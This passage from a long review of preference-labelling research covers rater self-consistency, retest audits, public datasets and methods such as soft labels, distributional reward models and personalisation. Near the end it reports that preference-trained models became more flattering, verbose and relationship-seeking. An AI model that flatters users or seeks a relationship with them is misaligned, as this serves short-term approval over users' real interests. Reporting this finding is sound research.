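In Moody's example, the tasters compare the recipes again later in the interview. Forty people switch from A to B and 40 from B to A, while 97 choose A twice and 73 choose B twice. Moody reasons that guessers repeat their first choice as often as they switch, and so doubles the 80 who switched to get 160 guessers, or 64% of the panel.

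That is only one way to get these numbers. Suppose instead that nobody is purely guessing, but 58% of people choose A four times out of five and 42% choose B four times out of five. The votes, retest agreement and variance would be the same. Asking each person four times would start to distinguish the two explanations, since 44% of Moody's panel would give the same answer every time, compared with 41% of this one. The identity therefore measures how much people's tendencies differ, but does not separate guessers from people with opinions. *A Model for Repeat Paired Comparison Preference Tests* (Buchanan, 1988) presents a more detailed model that lets people abstain and estimates each person's ability to tell the products apart.

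Moody recommends discarding everyone who switches, which raises recipe A's share from 55% to 57% and makes its lead easier to detect. In a collection of 119 tests, this procedure found 13 significant differences that asking only once would have missed. It suits a company looking for a winner, but a developer who did the same with preference labels would lose the evidence that many raters had only weak preferences.

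### How often people repeat their labels

Researchers rarely ask raters to label the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on natural language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, over half of them about machine translation. They then asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, and to label them again two weeks later. They chose items that earlier raters had disagreed on.

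| What people had to decide | Same rater, two weeks apart | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a post is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Overall, two raters disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. Raters' inconsistency with themselves is therefore enough to account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between raters. (This reasoning still holds with three possible labels, because the difference between the two rates is the sum of the variances for each label.) The gap between the rates was 6 points for offensive posts and 14 points for sentence inference, although most people would expect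 values to matter more for offensive posts. With only 16 raters, the ordering of the two tasks is rough.

The inconsistency was also spread across raters rather than confined to a few careless people, since individual retest agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so developers have little basis for screening out unstable raters in advance.

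A person can be sure of one answer now and just as sure of a different one later, so asking raters how sure they are is a poor substitute for asking them the same question again. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let raters mark several labels if more than one seemed right. They marked just one in 83% of responses, and the paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people who each hold a clear view. But raters in the two-week test changed 27% of their labels on the same kind of task.

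Knowing the task well doesn't guarantee stable labels either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels the expert had invented, such as "contact" or "disruption". Across three attempts at each myth, made between five weeks and ten months apart, the boundaries were fairly stable (a κ of 0.47 to 0.73) but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, many changes came from starting the same label one step earlier or later. A retest scored only on exact matches counts such a small shift as a complete change of mind, as it would a rater's move from "slightly better" to "much better".

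Abercrombie and colleagues propose considering raters' agreement with one another alongside each rater's consistency when labelling the same item again. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, the item is probably subjective. If they are neither consistent with themselves nor in agreement with one another, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To check this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories were not significantly related to the measured agreement.

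This is weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers barely agreed on some tasks (κ was 0.02 for one and 0.11 for another). The measurements for individual items were also noisy, since with 16 raters an item's retest agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, enough to move many items from one category to another. The averages over all the items are much more reliable.

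### Splitting a score into its sources

Ratings on a scale allow a finer breakdown. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + rater + occasion + (item × rater) + (item × occasion) + (rater × occasion) + remainder.

Suppose the overall mean is 3.5 and a blunt but accurate answer is half a point better than average. One rater marks 0.6 points too strictly, takes off another 0.8 because they dislike bluntness, and takes off 0.4 more because they are tired today. A momentary lapse lowers the score by a further 0.2. The score is then 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 2. A *variance component* is the variance of one of these terms across all the ratings, so it shows how much that source contributes to the spread.

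Lasting differences in values belong in the item × rater term, which is the part of a person's opinion of an item that persists across occasions and isn't explained by the item's general quality or the person's general strictness. Fatigue adds to the rater × occasion term if it makes someone stricter for a day, to the occasion term if it affects the whole panel, and to the remainder if it causes scattered mistakes.

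The same raters have to score the same items on at least two occasions, because a lasting dislike of an answer and a momentary lapse look identical in a single rating. For this reason, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* required two ratings from each listener to calculate its "beholder index", which is private taste as a share of all variance except residual variance.

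Correlations give a quick version of the same calculation. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* had people rate photographs of strangers twice. A person's two sets of ratings of how masculine or feminine the faces looked correlated at 0.87, and two people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the correlation between people by the correlation within a person shows that people shared about 91% of their stable judgement of gender but only 60% for dominance.

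In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), the ranking of language models depended heavily on who rated them. Three people rated emojis that the models had chosen to match 290 sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random sources, and the interaction between rater and item accounted for another 22.9%. The choice of model, which the test was supposed to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total variation in scores. Leaving out one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out a different one put it last. A reliable ranking would need an estimated 27 raters.

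Developers rarely ask the same rater a question twice, partly because repeats add little precision to the average. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of 299 students in clinical training, each rated by three people on two occasions. Raters accounted for 59% of the variance and occasions for 18%. These figures imply that six ratings of a student have a reliability of about 0.65 (where 1 is perfect) if six people each rate once, but only about 0.5 if three people each rate twice. A developer who wants the most precise average should therefore pay for new raters instead of repeat ratings, but without repeat ratings the developer cannot tell why raters disagree.

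### Which observation exposes which cause

Most causes of disagreement have a test of their own, in which one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Possible cause | What to do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater offset | Give everyone some of the same items | One person scores nearly all of them higher or lower than the others do |
| Context | Put the same item among better and worse ones | Its score changes with its neighbours |
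| Position | Swap the order of the two responses | Choices follow the position instead of the response |
| Fatigue | Randomise when in a session each item appears | The same items get different judgements late in the session |
| Unstable preference | Repeat items on another day | Raters contradict their own earlier answers |
| Different readings of the question | Ask what raters took it to mean, or ask something narrower | The split shrinks when the wording is precise |
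| Different values | Record raters' backgrounds and reasons | The split survives the other tests and matches what raters say they care about |

For the fatigue test, it is essential that each rater sees the items in random order, because later items may otherwise differ from earlier ones, as they may have in the tweet-labelling project. With a random order, the items in the first and last hours differ only by chance.

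The order of the responses needs similar care. If the developer randomises it once for each rater and keeps it for the repeat, a rater who always clicks the response on the left will seem to firmly prefer whichever response was there. A whole panel of such raters would look like two equal camps with perfect retest agreement. Randomising the order again for every showing brings their retest agreement down to 50%.

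### Clues in how people read

Recording how raters read might provide some of this information without a second session. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three raters judged each pair.

Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. Such rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Raters who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They may have found the choice difficult, in which case a forced vote makes them look more divided than they are.

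The differences in how raters read are too small to explain why someone chose a particular label. Raters who disagreed made an average of 2.56 moves between sections of the page, and raters who agreed made 2.42, a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Slow reading could also reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar subject or a conscientious rater. Each person judged only ten pairs, so the study provides little evidence about long shifts, and nobody judged a pair twice. Recording how people read and having them judge the same pairs again later would show whether those who hesitate are also those who change their answers.

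The study directly tested whether position affected people's choices, which is rare, by having the software randomly assign each response to a side. The result (p = 0.59) implies a split of about 50.5 to 49.5 over nearly 3,000 choices, so any general preference for one side was very small. People also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially one they rejected. Several raters may therefore agree because they all missed an important error in the last paragraph.

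### How repeated questions can mislead

Retest agreement is too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone is guessing, but 30% of the time they recognise the pair and give the same answer as before. Retest agreement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, while agreement between raters is still 50%. The 15-point gap looks like lasting disagreement, although no one has a preference.

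A longer interval helps but also gives people time to change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two studies that varied the delay, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the delay grew, possibly because people forgot their first answers or changed their opinions. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks as a compromise. Moody raises the opposite problem, that people with no preference might deliberately pick the other product the second time to be fair.

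If a bad working condition never changes, its effect on ratings looks like a stable opinion. For example, tiredness might raise night-shift workers' chance of choosing a comforting response from 50% to 80%. If half the panel works nights in both sessions, the variance of p_i is 0.0225 and the gap is 4.5 points, even though every rater would have a 50% chance of choosing it when rested. Moving people to the other shift for the second session would show that the difference comes from the shift. If the entire panel works nights, every p_i rises together, so the identity can't be used to detect the problem.

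Raters who understand the question differently are even harder to identify, because they too can be consistent. If one reads "helpful" as "informative" and another as "supportive", their disagreement looks like a conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest *differential item functioning* analysis, a way to find questions that two groups answer differently even when the people compared are similar on what the test measures. A simpler check is to ask raters separately which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If they agree on both, they see the same qualities in the responses but differ over what "helpful" means. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, while others may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support. The developer can separate these two cases only by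 defining "helpful" clearly.

A tired rater whose accuracy on difficult pairs has slipped from 80% to 65% can still pass attention checks. Comparing the rater's work on the same kinds of item early and late in a session is a better test, because it measures performance on the rating task itself.

Very high retest agreement could even mean that a rater has handed the work to a chatbot, but stability is a poor way to tell a machine from a person. Shvets suggests treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign, citing a study in which a third to nearly half of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. The language models in Shvets's experiment repeated their labels more often than the expert did, but the comparison involved only one person, and the models repeated the task almost immediately. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three AI judges on comparisons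 of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent of them gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

### What the public datasets record

To use the retest identity, a developer needs several raters for each item, a consistent ID for each rater, and some items that the same rater has rated more than once. Each of the main public datasets lacks at least one of these.

| Dataset | Several raters per item | Same rater judged an item again |
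|---|---|---|
| PRISM | No | Only by accident |
| HelpSteer2 | Yes, but without rater identities | No way to tell |
| MultiPref | Yes, four | No planned repeats |
| MT-Bench | For some items | No |
| PluriHarms | Yes, 100 | Similar requests only |

In 2026, Jha tried to compare groups of raters in MultiPref, MT-Bench, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but could use only the first two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation. Jha reports that HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed each rater's scores separately in their study of diverging preferences. Separate scores without rater identities are enough to calculate agreement between raters, but not to check whether one person is consistent.

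Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data on human raters' self-consistency in existing benchmarks, including MT-Bench. The three-day retest described earlier doesn't fill this gap because its participants judged responses to their own requests, so no two people saw the same pair. The video-comparison study came closer, but only one of its raters judged every pair twice.

Recording more would take little extra effort. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists rater identifiers and completion times among the details worth publishing, and describes collecting written reasons. The tests in this section also require the date and time of each label, its place in the session, the order of the responses, the exact wording of the question and any "tie" or "neither" answers. A random code can replace the rater's name, although detailed background information could still identify someone in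 a small panel.

### A small audit

A developer could run most of these tests with 60 raters and 30 pairs of responses. Each rater would judge all 30 pairs during ordinary work and again at least two weeks later, for a total of 3,600 judgements. MultiPref contains nearly 42,000 judgements, so the tests would add about 9% to the labelling for a dataset of that size.

The pairs should be ones that earlier raters disagreed on, since a unanimous pair has little disagreement to explain. The earlier votes shouldn't count towards the results, because some pairs will have looked disputed only by chance. In each session, a rater sees 15 randomly chosen pairs in the first hour of the shift and another 15 in the last, and the software randomizes the order of the two responses every time. Raters give their reasons only after judging a pair for the second time, so that writing down the reasons doesn't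 help them remember their first judgement.

To calculate agreement between raters, the developer should compare one person's answer in the first session with another person's answer in the second. Retest agreement also compares answers across the two sessions, so if the whole panel changes its mind in between, the change affects both figures equally. If the developer compared different raters within one session instead, a shared change would lower only retest agreement, and the developer would underestimate the lasting disagreement.

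For an evenly split pair, the gap between the two kinds of agreement would have a 95% interval of about ±13 percentage points. That is narrow enough to distinguish random choice (an expected gap of 0) from two firm camps (40.5 points), but too wide to detect a slight lasting difference. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points for a single pair would take about 380 raters. The average gap over all 30 pairs would be accurate to about ±2 points. The margin would be about ±4 points if the developer wants to generalise to other disputed pairs and true gaps vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points.

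The fatigue test would compare 1,800 early judgements with 1,800 late ones. If the developer marks the more comforting response in each pair in advance, the audit could detect a change of about 3 or 4 percentage points in how often tired raters choose it. Without this marking, shifts towards response A in one pair could cancel shifts towards B in another.

Comparisons between raters from different backgrounds would be much less precise. With 30 raters in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' votes on a single pair has a 95% interval of about ±25 percentage points in one session. The developer would have to combine pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether to refuse a risky request, and read the raters' written reasons alongside the votes. The developer would also have to treat those reasons with some caution, because people can invent a convincing explanation for a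 choice they made almost at random.

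## Alternatives to the plain average

A developer who finds that raters want different things still has to train a model on their labels. Some methods keep information that a majority label or a pooled fit discards, such as how close the vote was or who voted which way. Others remove labels that look wrong. Researchers have tested very few of these methods on real people who answered more than once.

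### Keeping the size of the majority

A *soft label* is the share of raters who preferred a response. If six of ten raters prefer A, the soft label is 0.6 and the training loss for that pair is

L = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B).

This is the average loss over the ten separate votes, so soft labels give the same result as a pooled fit to every vote. The best gap is again 0.41, whereas a majority label would increase the gap without limit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap, so it still can't distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are firmly divided.

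Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept one preference label per pair but added a margin that depends on agreement. If k of n voters prefer A, the margin and the loss are

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2) and L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. If 90% of raters prefer A in many similar pairs, a margin of 0.8 raises the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to 2.9. If 60% prefer A, a margin of 0.2 raises it only from 0.41 to 0.45. The method widens the gap where raters mostly agree and barely changes it where they are split.

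Most datasets have too few votes per pair to calculate such a margin, so the team had a language model, Llama 3 70B, vote ten times on each pair. This assumes that random variation in one model's answers resembles the differences between people. To test this, three people estimated, for 150 new pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs with several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain appeared where the researchers expected it, but it was small, and three people's guesses are weak evidence of how the public would actually vote.

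Later work has used more real votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of reward models on soft labels, with some votes from people and some from existing reward models. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), however, a study of sexist comments in Arabic dialects, soft labels brought a classifier closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved it further from them on unanimous ones. The classifier also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. Where differences in quality are clear, the plain average may be the better choice.

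### More detail from each rating

Raters often say how much they prefer a response. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied when this detail is worth using. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict those of the other 19.

Their baseline was a regularised average, which mixes the answers to one question with the usual answers to all questions:

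prediction = γ × (usual distribution) + (1 − γ) × (distribution for this question).

Suppose 25% of all answers are negative, but two of the four people who answered this question gave a negative score. With γ = 0.4, the predicted share of negative answers is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%. The alternative was a small neural network that took each person's exact score and learned from past questions how to combine the scores.

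With yes-or-no answers, the network was hardly better, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five-point answers it needed 44% fewer people than the average, and with 11-point answers 54% fewer. The average counts a −1 and a −5 alike when it estimates how many people are negative. A network can learn that one person is always harsh, so a −1 from them suggests milder scores from everyone else. This resembles removing a rater offset, but the network can also learn more complicated relationships. In principle it could use the answers of a reliable dissenter, whom consistency weighting would nearly ignore.

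Kagrecha and colleagues argue that the same approach could make RLHF cheaper. For 10,000 items with 20 ratings each, they estimate it would save 20%, after counting the extra ratings needed to train the network. However, they did not train a reward model, and their network relied on the same people answering every question, whereas labelling projects usually divide the items among many people.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. On average, about three people rated each response. The team then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement among raters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

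| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But the mean worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the results are stronger evidence against voting than against averaging. Using only unanimous ratings may have worked poorly because it left too little data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses. A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model reflects its raters' views more faithfully.

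The rating scale mattered less. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging categories and, for the two-point scale, dropping neutral answers. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail from existing ratings. People might have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

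The choice of raters had even smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. Yet conservative and Black raters had given the responses higher marks for emotional awareness. Perhaps they distinguished less between the responses, or perhaps GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to that of the other groups. Raters within every group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

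### A range of scores for each response

A reward model can predict a spread of scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning* and give two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The model can therefore explain a close vote without moving the means together.

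The categorical version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The chance that response A is preferred to response B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting half. This version can represent raters split into two camps, because the probabilities can have two peaks. But both versions draw the scores for A and B independently, so neither can represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

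To measure how much of the variation the text explains, the researchers calculate

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on both together. The categorical model's r² fell too, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Neither model knew which labels used which criterion, so the drop shows that the method can detect a hidden conflict. (It doesn't identify the cause, and random errors would also lower r².)

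The same models then scored harmful and safe answers to the jailbreak prompts described earlier.

| Model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
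| Categorical, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each response and rank responses by the "bottom 1%", the score each would exceed 99% of the time. A harmful answer that pleases helpfulness raters but appals harmlessness raters has a wide spread of scores, so its bottom score is low. Researchers found that predicting a distribution made the results worse until they also changed the rule for ranking responses.

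The bottom-1% rule also has drawbacks. Suppose 95% of people value one response at 2 and the other 5% value it at −3, while everyone values a second response at 0. The first has a mean of 1.75, but the rule ranks the second higher. Any group larger than 1% of the raters gets something close to a veto, which is useful against dangerous instructions but could suppress any answer that a few people strongly dislike.

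Preference labels also leave the scale of these distributions open. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no predicted choice. The order of the responses stays the same too, but the later training stage would treat every gap as twice as important. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar, τ₁, and a high bar, τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of people say yes, then

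s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁, where z = Φ⁻¹(q).

Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high one, the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. Fang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But they took the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the fitted spread partly reflects those models instead of the raters.

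Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real votes in which raters disagreed. Models that predicted a spread of scores detected disagreement better than ordinary models did, and most of them predicted raters' choices about as well. The models that detected disagreement best had been trained on raters' full five-point scores.

### Groups, individuals and juries

A *mixture* model assumes a small number of rater types, each with its own reward function. If w_k is the share of raters of type k, the probability of one rater's whole set of labels is

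Σ_k w_k × Π σ(r_k(preferred) − r_k(rejected)),

where the product runs over that person's labels. Training usually alternates between estimating each rater's likely type and refitting the reward functions. It needs a consistent ID for each rater and preferably many labels from each.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a type that predicts choices well may not match any real group or lasting value. They recommend checking that the same types appear in resampled data and predict answers to new questions. The result also depends on how the types are weighted. If a developer weights two types equally and the software then splits one of them, "prefers gentle answers", into two equally weighted types, the weight on gentle answers rises from half to two-thirds even though no one's preferences have changed.

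Ready-made groups have a similar problem when they are small, because their votes can differ by chance even if their tastes are identical.

Personalised models go further and learn something about each rater. The best test so far is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who invited back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated responses for the PRISM dataset. Their method gives each person a learned vector,

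e_i = Σ_k w_ik·V_k.

Each person i has a vector that combines shared building blocks V_k using weights w_ik specific to that person. The model receives this vector before the person's request. Part of the training uses a generic vector instead, so that the model can also serve people it has no data on.

Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which: the original Llama model, a pooled model trained on everybody's preferences, the personalised model, and one whose prompt described the participant. People preferred the pooled and personalised models, both trained on PRISM, to the other two, but the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

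There are several possible reasons. The original PRISM responses were limited to about 50 words, so ratings of them are weak evidence of how much detail someone wants, which is a common source of disagreement. People's tastes may also have changed in two years. And as Kirk and colleagues note, a pooled model can learn the usual preferences of people who write a certain kind of request, which is already a mild form of personalisation.

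Training on preferences also made the models more flattering, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. These traits, which people rewarded in short conversations, may not be good for users in the long run. Matching each person's preferences more accurately would not remove this problem.

The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models much as people had, but they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. This weakens the evidence for methods that researchers have tested only on simulated people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, gives each user personal weights on a set of shared reward functions. One of its tests used 84 artificial users, each assigned two traits, and an AI judge to compare the responses.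 The method also needs different users to judge the same requests, which the original PRISM data don't provide.

In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict each rater's own label, and the developer then chooses a panel of raters and combines their predicted labels. For the college chatbot described earlier, a jury with six low-income students among its 12 members would give information about Pell Grants far more weight than the customers as a whole do. Ali and colleagues cite jury learning as evidence that modelling individuals can recover minority views that majority voting loses. But if only three low-income students had labelled any data, all six seats would depend on their opinions.

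A stricter way to protect minorities is *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The summary example from the section on reward models shows how it works, with these utilities:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
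| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The worst-off rule selects medium, because every group then gets a utility of at least 1. But adding a constant to one group's utilities can change which option the rule selects without changing any preference label. A developer therefore has to set a zero point for each group before using the rule, for example by measuring improvement over the starting model.

### Using rater IDs to estimate the average

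Rater IDs can also help a developer who does want average utility but can't get it from anonymous labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a method that needs only pairs of choices by the same person, even if the choices concern different requests. Shirali and colleagues train a network on these pairs to predict how often someone who makes one choice also makes the other. They then use the network to predict how often a person would make the same choice twice, which lets them estimate the variance of p_i. A retest measures this variance directly.

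They convert this into V, the variance of the raters' utility differences, and use it to correct the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(d) + (α/2)·σ″(d)·V.

Here d is the average utility difference, σ″ is the second derivative of σ, and α sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 4, A wins 53.6% of comparisons. Given the true average of −0.4, the uncorrected formula predicts 40.1%. With α = 1 and the estimated V, the corrected formula predicts 47.5%, which removes about half of the error. The method is weaker when a rater makes both choices in one session, because a temporary effect such as tiredness could then look like a lasting preference.

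If one rater of every type judges each pair, a developer can recover average utility exactly from only the pairs on which all the raters agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that all the raters choose A, compared with all choosing B, are the product of e^(d_u) over the types, where d_u is type u's utility for A minus its utility for B. For n types, this product equals e^(n × average d). But if three of five raters prefer A by 2 and the other two prefer B by 4, all five will agree only about once in 540 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent method of this direct kind can use the pairs on which raters disagree.

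Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pair method on Anthropic's data with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation kept generating votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be hard to do with real raters. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores would be more practical.

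### Removing suspect labels

Data cleaning is based on the assumption that many unusual labels are mistakes. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained a model on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

| Treatment | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
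| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove a label if most of six reward models disagree with it | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove a label if GPT-4o disagrees with it | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only the most complex requests | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the labels that a majority of six reward models flagged was the only method that improved the score on all four datasets. Removing labels usually worked better than reversing them. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many came from poor requests, such as greetings or vague questions. Reversing a label can't help when neither response is clearly better.

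Keeping only complex requests also raised the score on three of the datasets, although this method does not use the labels. Some of the benefit of cleaning may come from better requests rather than fewer rating errors. The scoring is also somewhat circular, since a method that keeps labels other reward models agree with has an advantage when a reward model scores the result. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o, removal by the six models also did better than no cleaning.

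Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows which labels are wrong, so they can't say how many good ones each method removed. Cleaning could also remove labels that reflect minority preferences. Suppose 60 raters choose a gentle answer and 40 a blunt one, and the reward models also score the gentle answer higher. If cleaning removes 36 of the 40 minority labels, the vote becomes 60 to 4 and the best-fitting reward gap grows from 0.41 to 2.7. The cleaned data would look more consistent because most of the minority labels were gone. Asking the original raters to review a sample of the flagged labels would show how many they still stand by.

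### Can personal models learn unstable preferences?

The simplest personal model predicts that people will repeat their earlier answers. If everyone chooses A 80% of the time, this model is right 68% of the time, while a pooled model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. But if half the raters choose A 95% of the time and the others 5%, the personal model is right 90.5% of the time and the pooled model only 50%. Personalisation therefore helps when differences between people are large compared with each person's inconsistency.

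In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others depend on urgency or the task. Gârbacea concludes that the answer to instability is better models of preference, not less personalisation. That is reasonable, but a better model still needs evidence about which preferences last, and most datasets don't contain any.

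Gârbacea also answers the objection that pooled models are good enough, arguing that satisfied users have never seen what a personalised model could do for them. Participants in *PRISM-X* saw both kinds of model, and the difference was small. This result weakens Gârbacea's reply but doesn't refute it, because *PRISM-X* tested one method on one fairly small model, and a small average gain could hide large gains for people with unusual tastes.

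A developer may also want to give every user the same answer on some matters. Gârbacea would personalise tone, length and format but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concern length and format, so this approach would settle many of them. The developer would still need a common rule for when to refuse risky requests.

Detailed data on how people disagree don't supply such a rule either. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a city deciding whether to expand car-free streets, where 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model could describe all three views, argue from whichever priorities the user names, or give the three answers in those proportions. The data support all three approaches, so the developer has to choose.

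The table shows whose judgements each test relied on.

| Method | Who supplied the judgements | Did the same people answer again? |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | An AI model for training, three people for testing | No |
| Learned combination of detailed ratings | 39 people | No |
| Five treatments of disagreement | 1,095 people, with an AI judge scoring the trained models | No |
| Distributional preference learning | Raters in Anthropic's public data | No planned repeats |
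| Personalised training in *PRISM-X* | 530 people | Yes, after two years, but in new conversations |
| Reward factorization | Simulated users and an AI judge | No real people to ask |
| Learning from unanimous pairs | Three simulated types of rater | Simulated repeats only |
| Data cleaning | Existing human and AI labels, with AI models scoring the results | No |
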